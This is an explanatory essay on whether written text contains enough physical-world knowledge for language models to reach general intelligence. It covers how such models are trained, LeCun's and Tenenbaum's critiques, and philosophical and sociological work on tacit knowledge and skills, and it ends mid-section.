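# Whether Written Text Contains Enough Knowledge of the Physical World for General Intelligence

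## What the question asks and how language models learn from text

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether written text contains enough knowledge of the physical world for language models to reach general intelligence. Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. They can write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, and some researchers conclude that a system that predicts text well enough must have learned a lot about the world the text describes. Others think the method has a limit, because people never put most of what they know about the physical world into words. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks at New York University. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that today's systems manipulate language and that "they fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University,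 *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

### How a language model learns

A language model given the unfinished sentence "She let go of the glass and it fell to the" receives it as a row of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A good model puts most of the probability on "floor" and "ground", very little on "ceiling" and next to none on "because". The training procedure compares these probabilities with the next token in the original text, then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the row and predicts again.

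The network learns from text alone, without human labels or any contact with a real glass. It rates "floor" as more likely than "ceiling" in a sentence about a falling glass because of how words follow one another in other texts. A network that correctly predicts trillions of missing words may represent something about falling, or only something about sentences, and much of the dispute is over which.

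Developers call the long first stage pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 570 gigabytes of text, according to *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT-generated text on downstream tasks* (2023). DeepSeek used 32 to 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. The fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained those models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more with extra weight on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents. Many of the scientific papers in the training data were PDFs that the team converted to plain text, which leaves out the diagrams.

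A freshly pretrained model continues texts but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on pairs of prompts and good responses, still with the next-token objective, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The next stage uses human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training uses very little data compared with pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, the reward model's data included about 33,000 prompts. Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

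Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the learned judge with a rule, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that runs alongside it, using those attempts to update the network so that successful ones become more likely. This is trial and error, but in mathematics and coding the trials take place in symbols. Checking a final number against an answer key provides no information about how coffee slops in a cup. If a model gets better at questions about spilled coffee after this training, it probably already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining and now uses it better.

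A model can make much better use of what it has learned when it reasons in writing before answering. On a mathematics competition held in February 2026, DeepSeek's larger model scored 31.7% when it answered immediately and 95.2% with its longest reasoning. The gain was smaller, from 45.0% to 57.9%, on a test of short factual questions, which require less reasoning. A poor score from a model that answers immediately is therefore weak evidence about what it learned from text.

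### Three claims that sound like one

People who say that text is not enough can mean at least three things, and they often shift between them. Anyone who washes dishes, for example, knows to grip a wet glass harder than a dry one, and roughly how much harder.

The strongest claim is that this knowledge is absent from text. On this view, nobody wrote down how hard to squeeze a wet glass, so even a clever reader couldn't learn it from books. The claim is refuted for a given piece of knowledge if a model trained only on text correctly answers new questions about it and no document contained the answers, because the text must then have held enough to work them out. Failures are weaker evidence, since a better learner might find what this one missed. But the critics' case could survive even a perfect score, because examiners can question a text-only model only in words and will tend to ask about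 things that words can express. The score would not show how much people know that nobody can phrase as a question.

A more modest claim is that text contains the information, scattered across friction tables, accident reports and kitchen scenes in novels, but next-token prediction does not extract it. Perhaps a network can predict "floor" correctly from the habits of English alone, without forming a world model, an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and changes. Two kinds of finding would count against this claim. One is that a network trained only by prediction can handle unfamiliar situations. The other would come from probes, small models trained to read a given quantity from a larger model's internal activity. If a probe can recover the layout of a scene that a text only implies, prediction extracted at least that much. A new training method that extracted far more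 physical knowledge from the same books would be evidence for the claim.

Or the model may extract the knowledge but be unable to act on it. It can state that a wet glass needs a firmer grip, and explain why, but still be unable to turn that into a command for a finger motor. Evidence against this would have to come from a text-trained model steering a robot through tasks in places new to the robot. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, mentions Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. No robot can run on text alone, because its cameras and joints produce signals that books don't contain. A fairer test therefore compares how much practice two robots need, one starting from a text-trained model and the other from scratch. If the first needs far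 less, its model learned something from text that the robot could use.

Critics of language models do not always distinguish the limits of text from the limits of the models that learn from it. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world because they work in the discrete, fairly low-dimensional space of text tokens. That is a criticism of text. They also fault the models for limited causal reasoning and for having no persistent representation of the state of the world, but a better learner might overcome both limitations with the same text.

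Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that text's great advantage is that it leaves out detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" doesn't describe the bicycle or the thief, and on this view such omissions make general inference feasible for a computer. Rothschild also claims that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many subjects. Rothschild says this would be refuted by, for example, a video predictor with no language training whose continuations showed a strong grasp of causes, agents and numbers. The claim could be true even if text is insufficient for general intelligence, because language training could be necessary but not enough.

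### Why the successes of current models are hard to read

In August 2024 Rothschild asked ChatGPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. The answer was that the roll would move towards the low side, at a speed that depended on slope and friction, and might fall off the edge. This is sensible, at least for a roll lying on its side (one standing on its end would probably stay put). The answer may reflect learning from text, but nobody can tell from the answer alone, because GPT-4o is a multimodal model, meaning that its training also included images and sound.

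The same problem affects most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists images, audio and video alongside text and code in the pretraining data, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) calls the whole Gemini 3 series "natively multimodal". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 takes in both text and images, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. When a model like this solves a puzzle about gears, pictures of gears or reinforcement learning may have helped, so its success does not establish that text is enough. Its failures also pose a problem for critics who say text is not enough, because a lack of pictures alone cannot explain why a model trained on millions of them still gets the gears wrong.

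A cleaner test needs a model trained only on text, with no images, sound, video or sensor readings. GPT-3 is the usual choice. It predates both reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the spread of machine-written prose on the web, so its original version, before OpenAI tuned later ones on human feedback, comes close to showing what a model learns by predicting human writing. But GPT-3 is old, and a larger text-only model may succeed where it failed, so its successes are better evidence than its failures.

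Among newer candidates, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the most explicit, reporting pretraining on "a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens". DeepSeek-V4 very probably belongs in the same group, because its developers list only kinds of text in the pretraining data and say they are still working on multimodal ability. Olmo 3 is the most useful for careful work because the Allen Institute published its training data and a checkpoint from the end of each training stage. Researchers can search the data for contamination, meaning test questions or their answers, and compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. One variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to see how much each contributes.

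Even text-only training data can include text that people did not write. Olmo 3's later training includes synthetic examples with long chains of written reasoning. If a multimodal model wrote such examples, a text-only model could learn from them things the multimodal model had learned from pictures. That would still be evidence that words can convey the knowledge, but not that human writing already contained it.

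Another way round the problem is to compare a text-only model with a similar model that has vision. Ettinger and colleagues give scores on the same tests for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and its counterpart with vision, Qwen 3 VL 32B. The model with vision scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects (90.1 against 88.8), and on logic puzzles (96.1 against 88.3), but lower on a coding test (84.8 against 90.2). The models differ in more than vision, however, and none of these tests is about handling physical objects. Testing spatial problems on two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images would be much more informative.

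### What "general intelligence" means in this dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how to define general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues, who collect such definitions to criticise them, point out that the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. OpenAI's definition asks for systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and it is less clear whether this requires physical abilities. Plumbers and nurses do valuable work, but a system confined to a computer might still qualify if work on computers made up most of the total. Rothschild uses a less demanding standard, reasonably good inferences across a wide range of subjects, and expressly does not call this AGI.

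LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence" because human intelligence is itself specialised. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said machines need world models learned from sensory input, intuitive physics learned from something like video, consistent memory and the ability to plan actions. Intuitive physics is the everyday grasp of how objects move, fall, support and contain one another. In a public argument with Hassabis about general intelligence, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, LeCun said that robots still cannot do what any cat can. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place, along with everything from science to the 747.

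The difference is plainest in a reply that LeCun posted on X on 4 July 2026 to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. LeCun (2026) wrote that there is still no fully self-driving car, no car that learns to drive in a few hours of practice as a teenager does, and no domestic robot that can do what a ten-year-old manages the first time someone asks. He also wrote, "We don't even have robots that are nearly as smart as a house cat." No work that a system does on paper or on a computer, such as a proof or a working program, could answer these objections. A person who means desk work by "intelligence" could therefore concede all of them without changing their mind about language models. Part of LeCun's complaint is about how fast machines learn, and a robot might learn slowly for reasons that have little to do with what is in books.

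The definition of general intelligence determines what the evidence has to show. If the ability to do desk work is enough, it hardly matters that a model cannot move a hand. It would still matter if text lacked physical knowledge, because an engineer at a desk has to be right about loads and materials. If the definition includes physical competence, a system that still dropped a wet glass would not qualify, even if text contained everything there is to know about wet glasses and the system learned all of it through prediction.

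## The case that most human knowledge was never put into words

LeCun gave his best-known example in January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. If somebody pushes a table with an object on it, anyone knows that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said. He added that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it, because the information "is just not present in any text".

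LeCun used the table to illustrate his claim that text holds a tiny amount of information about the world compared with what people need to know. He thought writing the missing facts down by hand, as the Cyc project and others had been trying to do for 30 years, was just as hopeless. Fridman suggested that ten million such facts might at least give a machine a head start. LeCun answered that a cat knows about the table. When Fridman objected that cats have the benefit of evolution, LeCun said that they learn "like us", which for him means mostly by watching.

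LeCun's example moves from the claim that no text explains this to the different claim that no text contains the information. A novel might describe a drunk lurching into a table and wine spilling on the carpet without explaining friction, but a reader who had never seen a table could still learn something from enough scenes like that. Even the weaker claim, that no text explains this, is doubtful if taken literally, since mechanics textbooks discuss crates on accelerating trucks, including crates that slide because the truck pulls away too sharply. Objects on a table also slide if someone pushes it hard enough, so a careful answer depends on how hard the push is. Language models now answer the table question correctly, but even if this example fails, LeCun could still be right that a lot of other knowledge is missing from text.

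At this point he accepted learning by prediction but objected to using only text. Asked whether filling in blanks could solve intelligence for both language and vision, he called it "the best shot at the moment".

### Language as one kind of compression

In August 2022, LeCun and Jacob Browning, a postdoc at New York University working on the philosophy of AI, argued for this conviction in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had recently declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. Browning and LeCun asked how such systems can be so smart and yet so limited, and they attributed the limits to language rather than to the AI.

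Browning and LeCun reject an old idea in philosophy and early AI research, that knowing something means having the right sentence and grasping how it connects to other true sentences. If that were correct, a machine could learn everything by reading everything. They argue that language is only one way of representing things, and that every way of representing things keeps some information and drops the rest. Language works well for describing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them at a high level of abstraction, but poorly for describing irregular shapes, the way objects move, the workings of a complex mechanism and the small adjustments that keep a surfer on a wave.

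Images, recordings, graphs and maps capture some of what language leaves out. IKEA's assembly instructions are drawings without text, and visitors get around New York by following the red or green line on a map. Know-how, or muscle memory, is another form of knowledge, which apprentices often learn by watching and copying. Each form also has gaps. For example, a picture can't express the "either" in "either Picasso or Twombly", though a sentence easily can.

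In their musical comparison, reading a score is very different from hearing a recording, and being able to play the piece is different again. Somebody could memorise every note of a sonata and still be unable to play a bar of it. On this view, a model that has read everything ever written about surfing has only the equivalent of the score. Theories of tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do or recognise but cannot fully state, take this idea much further.

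Browning and LeCun think that sentences depend on what readers already know, much as a musical score depends on the pianist already knowing how to play. In "The box was in the pen," the pen could be an ink pen or a playpen, but readers who know roughly how big these things are can tell that it's a playpen. People share so much nonverbal understanding that they can leave nearly everything out of what they say, which is why a diner can order in a few words. Browning and LeCun also cite research on children's reading, which suggests that comprehension depends mainly on how much a child already knows about the topic.

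This is the most persuasive part of the essay because it explains why obvious facts would be missing from text in particular. Writing them down would waste the reader's time, so writers tend to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious, a tendency researchers call reporting bias.

Browning and LeCun accept that language models understand something. They reason that any puzzle has a few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that has to predict the answer must learn some real skill, such as solving word problems or explaining jokes. But they call this "shallow understanding" and compare it to that of students who have picked up their professor's jargon without knowing what they are talking about. They wrote that a model could explain how to do long division without being able to do it, or explain which words are offensive and then use them. They also compare such a system to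 a mirror, which can reflect almost anything and looks deep but is only a centimetre thick. They conclude that even if a system trained on language alone until "the heat death of the universe", it would never approximate human intelligence.

Some of their evidence came from the failures of 2022 models, which by their account had the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph. Current models can do long division and read very long documents, so those failures were never good evidence about what text contains.

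### The argument in steps

At its strongest, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching and acting, and they hold it in a nonverbal form. (Empirical.)
2. Language is a poor medium for shapes, movements and physical skills. (Empirical, though Browning and LeCun support it mainly with examples.)
3. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already, which includes most of the obvious facts about objects. (Empirical.)
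4. No learner can work out the missing knowledge from the text that people did write, however much of it there is. (Empirical.)
5. Human-level intelligence requires the missing knowledge. (Partly empirical and partly a matter of definition.)

Conclusion: a system trained only on text cannot reach human-level intelligence.

Browning and LeCun's argument fails if a learner could work out what writers left unsaid, yet they say less about this than about any other part of it. They write that language is "just the wrong kind of thing" for approximating deep understanding, which comes close to restating their conclusion. Their own account of communication gives some reason to doubt that claim. If writers take the sizes of boxes and pens for granted, those sizes affect what they write next, and a network that knew something about them would predict the next sentence better. Browning and LeCun accept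 this kind of reasoning for puzzles and jokes, but they give little reason why it wouldn't extend to physical knowledge.

The argument is stronger for skills. It is hard to believe that any number of surfing memoirs could teach a reader exactly when to shift their weight. But the clearest examples of knowledge that text lacks tend to be skills like surfing, which a system could presumably do without and still be very intelligent. Facts that any intelligent system does need, such as that objects move with the table they sit on, are implied in so much writing that a good learner might well work them out. The argument therefore depends on there being a large body of knowledge that general intelligence requires and text doesn't reveal. Judging by eye whether a shelf will hold or a full pan will spill might qualify, but neither the podcast nor the essay shows how much of this knowledge there is.

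The claim that most human knowledge was never put into words is hard to make precise, because there is no agreed way to count knowledge. LeCun usually supports the claim by comparing the number of bytes that reach a young child's brain through the eyes with the number in a language model's training text. This comparison is at best an indirect measure of what the child or the model knows.

### How the claim changed between 2022 and 2026

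In June 2023, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Viva Tech conference in Paris, "Most of human knowledge has nothing to do with language" (quoted in TheWrap's *Dogs Are Smarter Than Current Artificial Intelligence, Meta AI Chief Says*). As an example, he said that AI could pass the bar exam but could not learn to load a dishwasher. In March 2024, in another Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that most of our knowledge comes "through our observation and interaction with the real world, not through language".

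The 2024 version is easier to defend but proves less, because what people learn from experience may also be in books. For example, most people learn that ice is slippery by slipping on it, but writers have often mentioned it too.

By May 2025 he was talking more about method. Language Log quotes him telling the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). That November he told Meta he was leaving, and his new company, AMI Labs, reportedly raised $1 billion to build an alternative. He now has a large stake in the claim, though he was making it long before the company existed.

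LeCun's main concession is that he believes in language models for coding and mathematics, because in those fields "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". He said language models are "just never going to get there" for everyday matters that take some common sense, and certainly for planning. Both remarks come from an interview in *AI for the Real World*, online by June 2026, with Gamble, whose firm is an investor in AMI Labs.

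The concession fits the original argument well. If mathematical reasoning consists of manipulating symbols, a text-trained system can practise mathematics itself, whereas it can only read descriptions of surfing. But the concession also retracts part of the 2022 essay, in which Browning and LeCun wrote that language models had a shallow understanding of "everything". A system that proves new theorems does more than repeat a professor's jargon. LeCun seemed to accept this in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that current AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

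The limits of this exception are unclear. Much of engineering, law and theoretical physics is also work with symbols, and people in those fields rely on physical intuition or common sense to very different degrees. If the exception covers most desk work, LeCun and his opponents disagree mainly about robots and everyday life, but if it covers only problems with checkable answers, he is still predicting failure across much of desk work too.

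More importantly, LeCun no longer limits his complaint to text. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a language model misses most of what matters physically, even when it is trained on both text and images converted into tokens. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that in Seoul he granted that today's models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well, but said they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world.

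The 2022 argument was about what text lacks, but much of the 2026 argument is about what language models fail to learn whatever data they are trained on. In Seoul, LeCun again brought up that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do. Either problem might explain this, or the robots' hands might not be dexterous enough.

LeCun's alternative is to learn from video. In a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he explains that a language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Most of the fine detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway, so he wants the system to learn an abstract representation that drops this detail, and to predict that representation rather than the frame itself.

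### Tenenbaum's separation of language from thought

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, also thinks that language is not enough, but for a different reason. In his Daedalus essay *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), which draws on joint work with colleagues, he distinguishes two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is the implicit knowledge of a language's rules that lets a person produce and interpret sentences. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to think with language, which also requires logical and causal reasoning, a model of the world and an understanding of other people.

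Even GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, is good enough at the formal side of language to predict activity in the brain's language areas and how much a surprising twist slows a reader down. Tenenbaum writes that such models fall far short on the functional side. Little can be inferred about current systems from GPT-2's failures, but Tenenbaum also points to the uneven abilities of later models. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. This suggests that the model's abilities are not arranged like a person's, but it is weak evidence about missing physical knowledge because both tests were in mathematics.

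Tenenbaum and LeCun agree that thought comes before language, which LeCun told Gamble will be "an interface to a system that thinks". They disagree about where the thinking comes from. LeCun expects a machine to acquire its world model by watching and predicting, as he believes babies and cats do. Tenenbaum holds that brains can model the world from the start, rather than gaining that ability by learning to predict patterns in images, speech or other sensory data. Mice can model the world with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours and without a massive body of training data. If Tenenbaum is right, switching from text to video would not be enough, because a system that starts with only the ability to predict would still lack the machinery for building models.

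Evidence from infants doesn't clearly favour either LeCun or Tenenbaum. LeCun told Manyika that babies work out at around eight months that objects fall, and that they drop toys from their highchairs to check. Tenenbaum could accept this and still say that the babies were born able to build a model and are now filling in the details.

The two also differ over what language models are good for. Tenenbaum would use them for translation. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described scenes of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, some near the middle and some at the edge. People judged whether a bump to the table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. A language model turned each description into code for a simulation, which the team ran. The averaged results predicted people's judgments almost as well as in an earlier version of the study that used pictures.

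This supports Browning and LeCun on one point, since a short description was enough once something else supplied the physics. It gives less support to the claim that nobody ever put such knowledge into words. Tenenbaum acknowledges that human scientists wrote at least part of the world-modelling code in this line of work, so people can write down a useful amount of intuitive physics in a programming language. But how blocks topple is a small part of what a cat knows, and nobody has written a program for the rest.

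## The case that skills cannot be learned from descriptions

Browning and LeCun point out that someone could memorise a sonata and still be unable to play it. Philosophers made this point decades before language models existed, arguing that no description of a skill, however complete, amounts to having the skill. If they were right, better books wouldn't supply what the reader lacks.

### Knowing how and knowing that

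The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the classic case in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), which attacked the view that acting intelligently means first considering some statement and then acting on it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick that comes to mind. The opponent memorises all this advice but may still play badly, because they don't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

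Ryle argues that further facts about when to use each maxim wouldn't be enough for the opponent either, and he illustrates this with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see it. The teacher can keep adding such statements forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one statement from others, and another statement doesn't provide that ability.

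Ryle's general argument is that some intelligent acts must happen without first considering a rule. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required it, each act of considering a rule would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle thinks the rules come later, as when people who can already cook write recipes for beginners.

Philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct this argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. It works well against the idea that people must consult a rule before they act, but less well against the idea that skilled people know certain facts and use them without consulting anything. In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular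 way of riding is a way for you to ride. But somebody watching a cyclist could know this and still not know how to ride, so Stanley and Williamson add that the rider has to grasp the fact in a practical way.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argued that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their account seriously. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the account highly contested and notes that philosophers on both sides have since proposed alternatives. But even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a book could state the relevant fact and leave the reader unable to grasp it in the practical way, so whether skills can be learned from text doesn't depend much on this dispute.

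*Know How*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book on the subject, suggests that many philosophers may have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play. Similarly, a language model's lack of hands doesn't prove that it lacks know-how, so a critic has to show that it is missing something besides hands.

Ryle also applies his argument to intellectual skills. His examples include chess, jokes and reasoning, and he counts mathematics and literary style among the skills that a teacher cannot pass on as information. Yet DeepSeek-V4, which very probably learned from text alone, can solve nearly all the problems in a mathematics competition. This suggests either that Ryle was wrong about mathematics or that training on text is not much like being told things.

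The second explanation is much more plausible. Ryle wrote that people learn methods through practice, helped by criticism and examples. A language model's training, with its trillions of corrected predictions, is closer to practice than to memorising maxims. But it is practice at producing text. This carries over directly to writing a proof, which consists of text, but it's much less obvious that it carries over to riding a bicycle.

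### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's phrase could mean either that people cannot put all of this knowledge into words at any one time, or that nobody could ever do so.

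Polanyi also stated a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who begins to tip to one side must steer a curve towards that side, and the radius of the curve must be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance:

r ∼ v² / α

A leaning bicycle falls because gravity tips it further over. Steering into the lean counteracts this by moving the wheels back towards the rider's centre of gravity. The effect is stronger on tighter curves and at higher speeds. Physics Today's *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding* gives the radius of the curve needed as R = v² / (g sin A), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and A is the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour), a rider leaning five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and a rider leaning ten degrees needs one of about 15 metres. At half that speed,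 a five-degree lean needs a radius of only about 7 metres.

A beginner who has memorised all this will still fall off. People don't sense their lean in degrees, and by the time they had worked out the radius, the lean would have changed. Even with the right radius, they would not know how hard to push the handlebars, or when. The formula describes a steady turn, not how to get into one or recover from a wobble. Most people who ride well have never heard of it.

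The rule also doesn't fully explain how a bicycle stays up, because the bicycle evidently does some of the balancing itself. Physics Today's *The stability of the bicycle* notes that a riderless bicycle stays up for about 20 seconds after being pushed and released, but would fall in about 2 seconds if it were standing still.

However, the example shows only that people cannot turn this formula into a skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who remarks that a robot with much faster reactions might be able to ride by following it. The robot would also need sensors to measure speed and lean, and software to convert a radius into a movement of the handlebars, but engineers can write specifications for those too. If such a robot could ride, the beginner's trouble comes from slow human reactions at least as much as from anything the description leaves out.

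*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that a robot's success cannot change what a human cyclist knows, or how the cyclist knows it, and that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is about. This seems right about human knowledge. But whether text is enough for a machine depends on whether a written description of the task would suffice for some learner, even if it would not suffice for a person, so Collins's approach is more useful here.

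### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, argues that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three things. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could describe if they made the effort. They may not bother, may want to keep it secret, or may not realise that the other person needs to be told. By definition, text could supply all of this knowledge, although existing text may not. The obvious facts that writers leave out because readers already know them are mostly of this kind.

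Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins also points out that skilled typists slow down if they attend to the keys, while an automatic typing machine does not, so he treats the limitation as a fact about human bodies and not about the task. Text could therefore supply somatic knowledge in principle, at least to a machine with suitable sensors and motors. But the text would have to contain measurements and equations that nobody has produced for most skills.

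Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. Collins's examples are the rules of language and the knowledge needed to cycle through traffic. He holds that people can acquire it only through socialisation, or living among those who have it. He considers it the hardest of the three kinds to make explicit, so a book of rules would be a poor way to convey it.

This ranking seems odd because language models learned the rules of language best. GPT-3 wrote fluent English after training only on text. Either this part of collective knowledge doesn't require socialisation, or reading an enormous amount of what people have written to one another can replace much of it. Traffic customs are harder to learn from text, because cyclists and drivers settle who goes first partly by glances and small movements that hardly anyone writes down, and the customs differ from one city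 to the next.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Collins had earlier studied what happens when experts try to learn a skill from written reports. The TEA laser is a gas laser that operates at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge normally collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it two years later. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and interviewed their members in depth (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

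Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. In two cases, people described trying and failing to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

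The electrodes are an example of what the papers left out. One laboratory was given the equations for their curved shape and led to believe that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory made them roughly with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked perfectly. The first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 if it had been told that rough electrodes would do. Someone could have written this advice in one sentence, but only after trying rough electrodes.

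Secrecy also played a part. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group was building a laser from it when Collins wrote, but had first phoned its authors to check the tolerances. Collins wrote that he could not categorically rule out a laboratory someday succeeding with publications alone, and that this new experimental field was probably unusually suitable for illustrating his thesis.

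The study is good evidence that the papers available around 1971 were not enough, but much weaker evidence that no text could have been, because there were few papers and some of their authors were deliberately withholding information. Most of the missing knowledge seems to have been relational.

Collins later brought up a detail that is a harder case for text. The inductance of the laser's top lead, an electrical connection, turned out to matter, and early builders who copied existing designs gave their lasers suitably short leads without knowing why. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reasonably asks whether this counts as knowledge at all, since nobody knew it. Either way, even an honest author with unlimited space would have had no reason to mention the lead.

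Something similar happened with measurements of sapphire's quality factor (Q), which indicates how long a crystal rings after being set vibrating. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) recounts that a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, while nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The Glasgow group measured more than 100 million in June 1999, after he had come back for another week.

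Collins thinks that a visitor can pick up habits that neither side notices, and things that are easier to point at than to describe. But he adds that scientists often come to recognise and explain such habits as they understand an experiment better, so by his account a lot of tacit knowledge eventually becomes explicit. He even suggests that a small addition to published reports could help others repeat the work.

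### Talking like an expert without being one

Collins's later work partly supports the other side. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) describes people who can converse expertly about a practical skill but cannot practise it. They learn to converse this way by spending time talking with practitioners. Sociologists who study a science often have this kind of expertise, and Collins himself did fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves.

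Collins accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it. If humans had no hands, we would presumably have no word for "grip". But he argues that an individual, such as someone colour-blind or deaf, can learn the language without sharing the other speakers' kind of body. In *Language as a repository of tacit knowledge* (2012), he says that such a person also acquires the practical understanding that goes with the language. Otherwise the division of labour would be impossible, because people constantly have to understand work they don't do. An architect, for instance, has to know what a bricklayer can reasonably manage.

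If language carries that much practical understanding, a text-only model might pick some of it up. But interactional experts talk with practitioners, who can correct them, whereas a model in pretraining only reads. They also start with a lifetime of ordinary physical experience. A sociologist who has never operated on anyone has still cut bread. The human cases therefore show that people who already have everyday physical experience can gain an expert's understanding through language, not that language can replace that experience.

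Interactional expertise might be most of what an adviser or manager needs, but by definition it does not include the ability to do the work, so it would not be enough for a robot to lay bricks.

### What many descriptions can reveal

*The Tiny, Grammar-Bound Island* (Jansen and Pooley, 2023) turns Polanyi's slogan into an argument against language models. The title comes from the philosopher Susanne Langer, who argued that pictures and music convey meanings that sentences cannot. Jansen and Pooley conclude that even a model trained on everything anyone has ever said would only produce more chatter.

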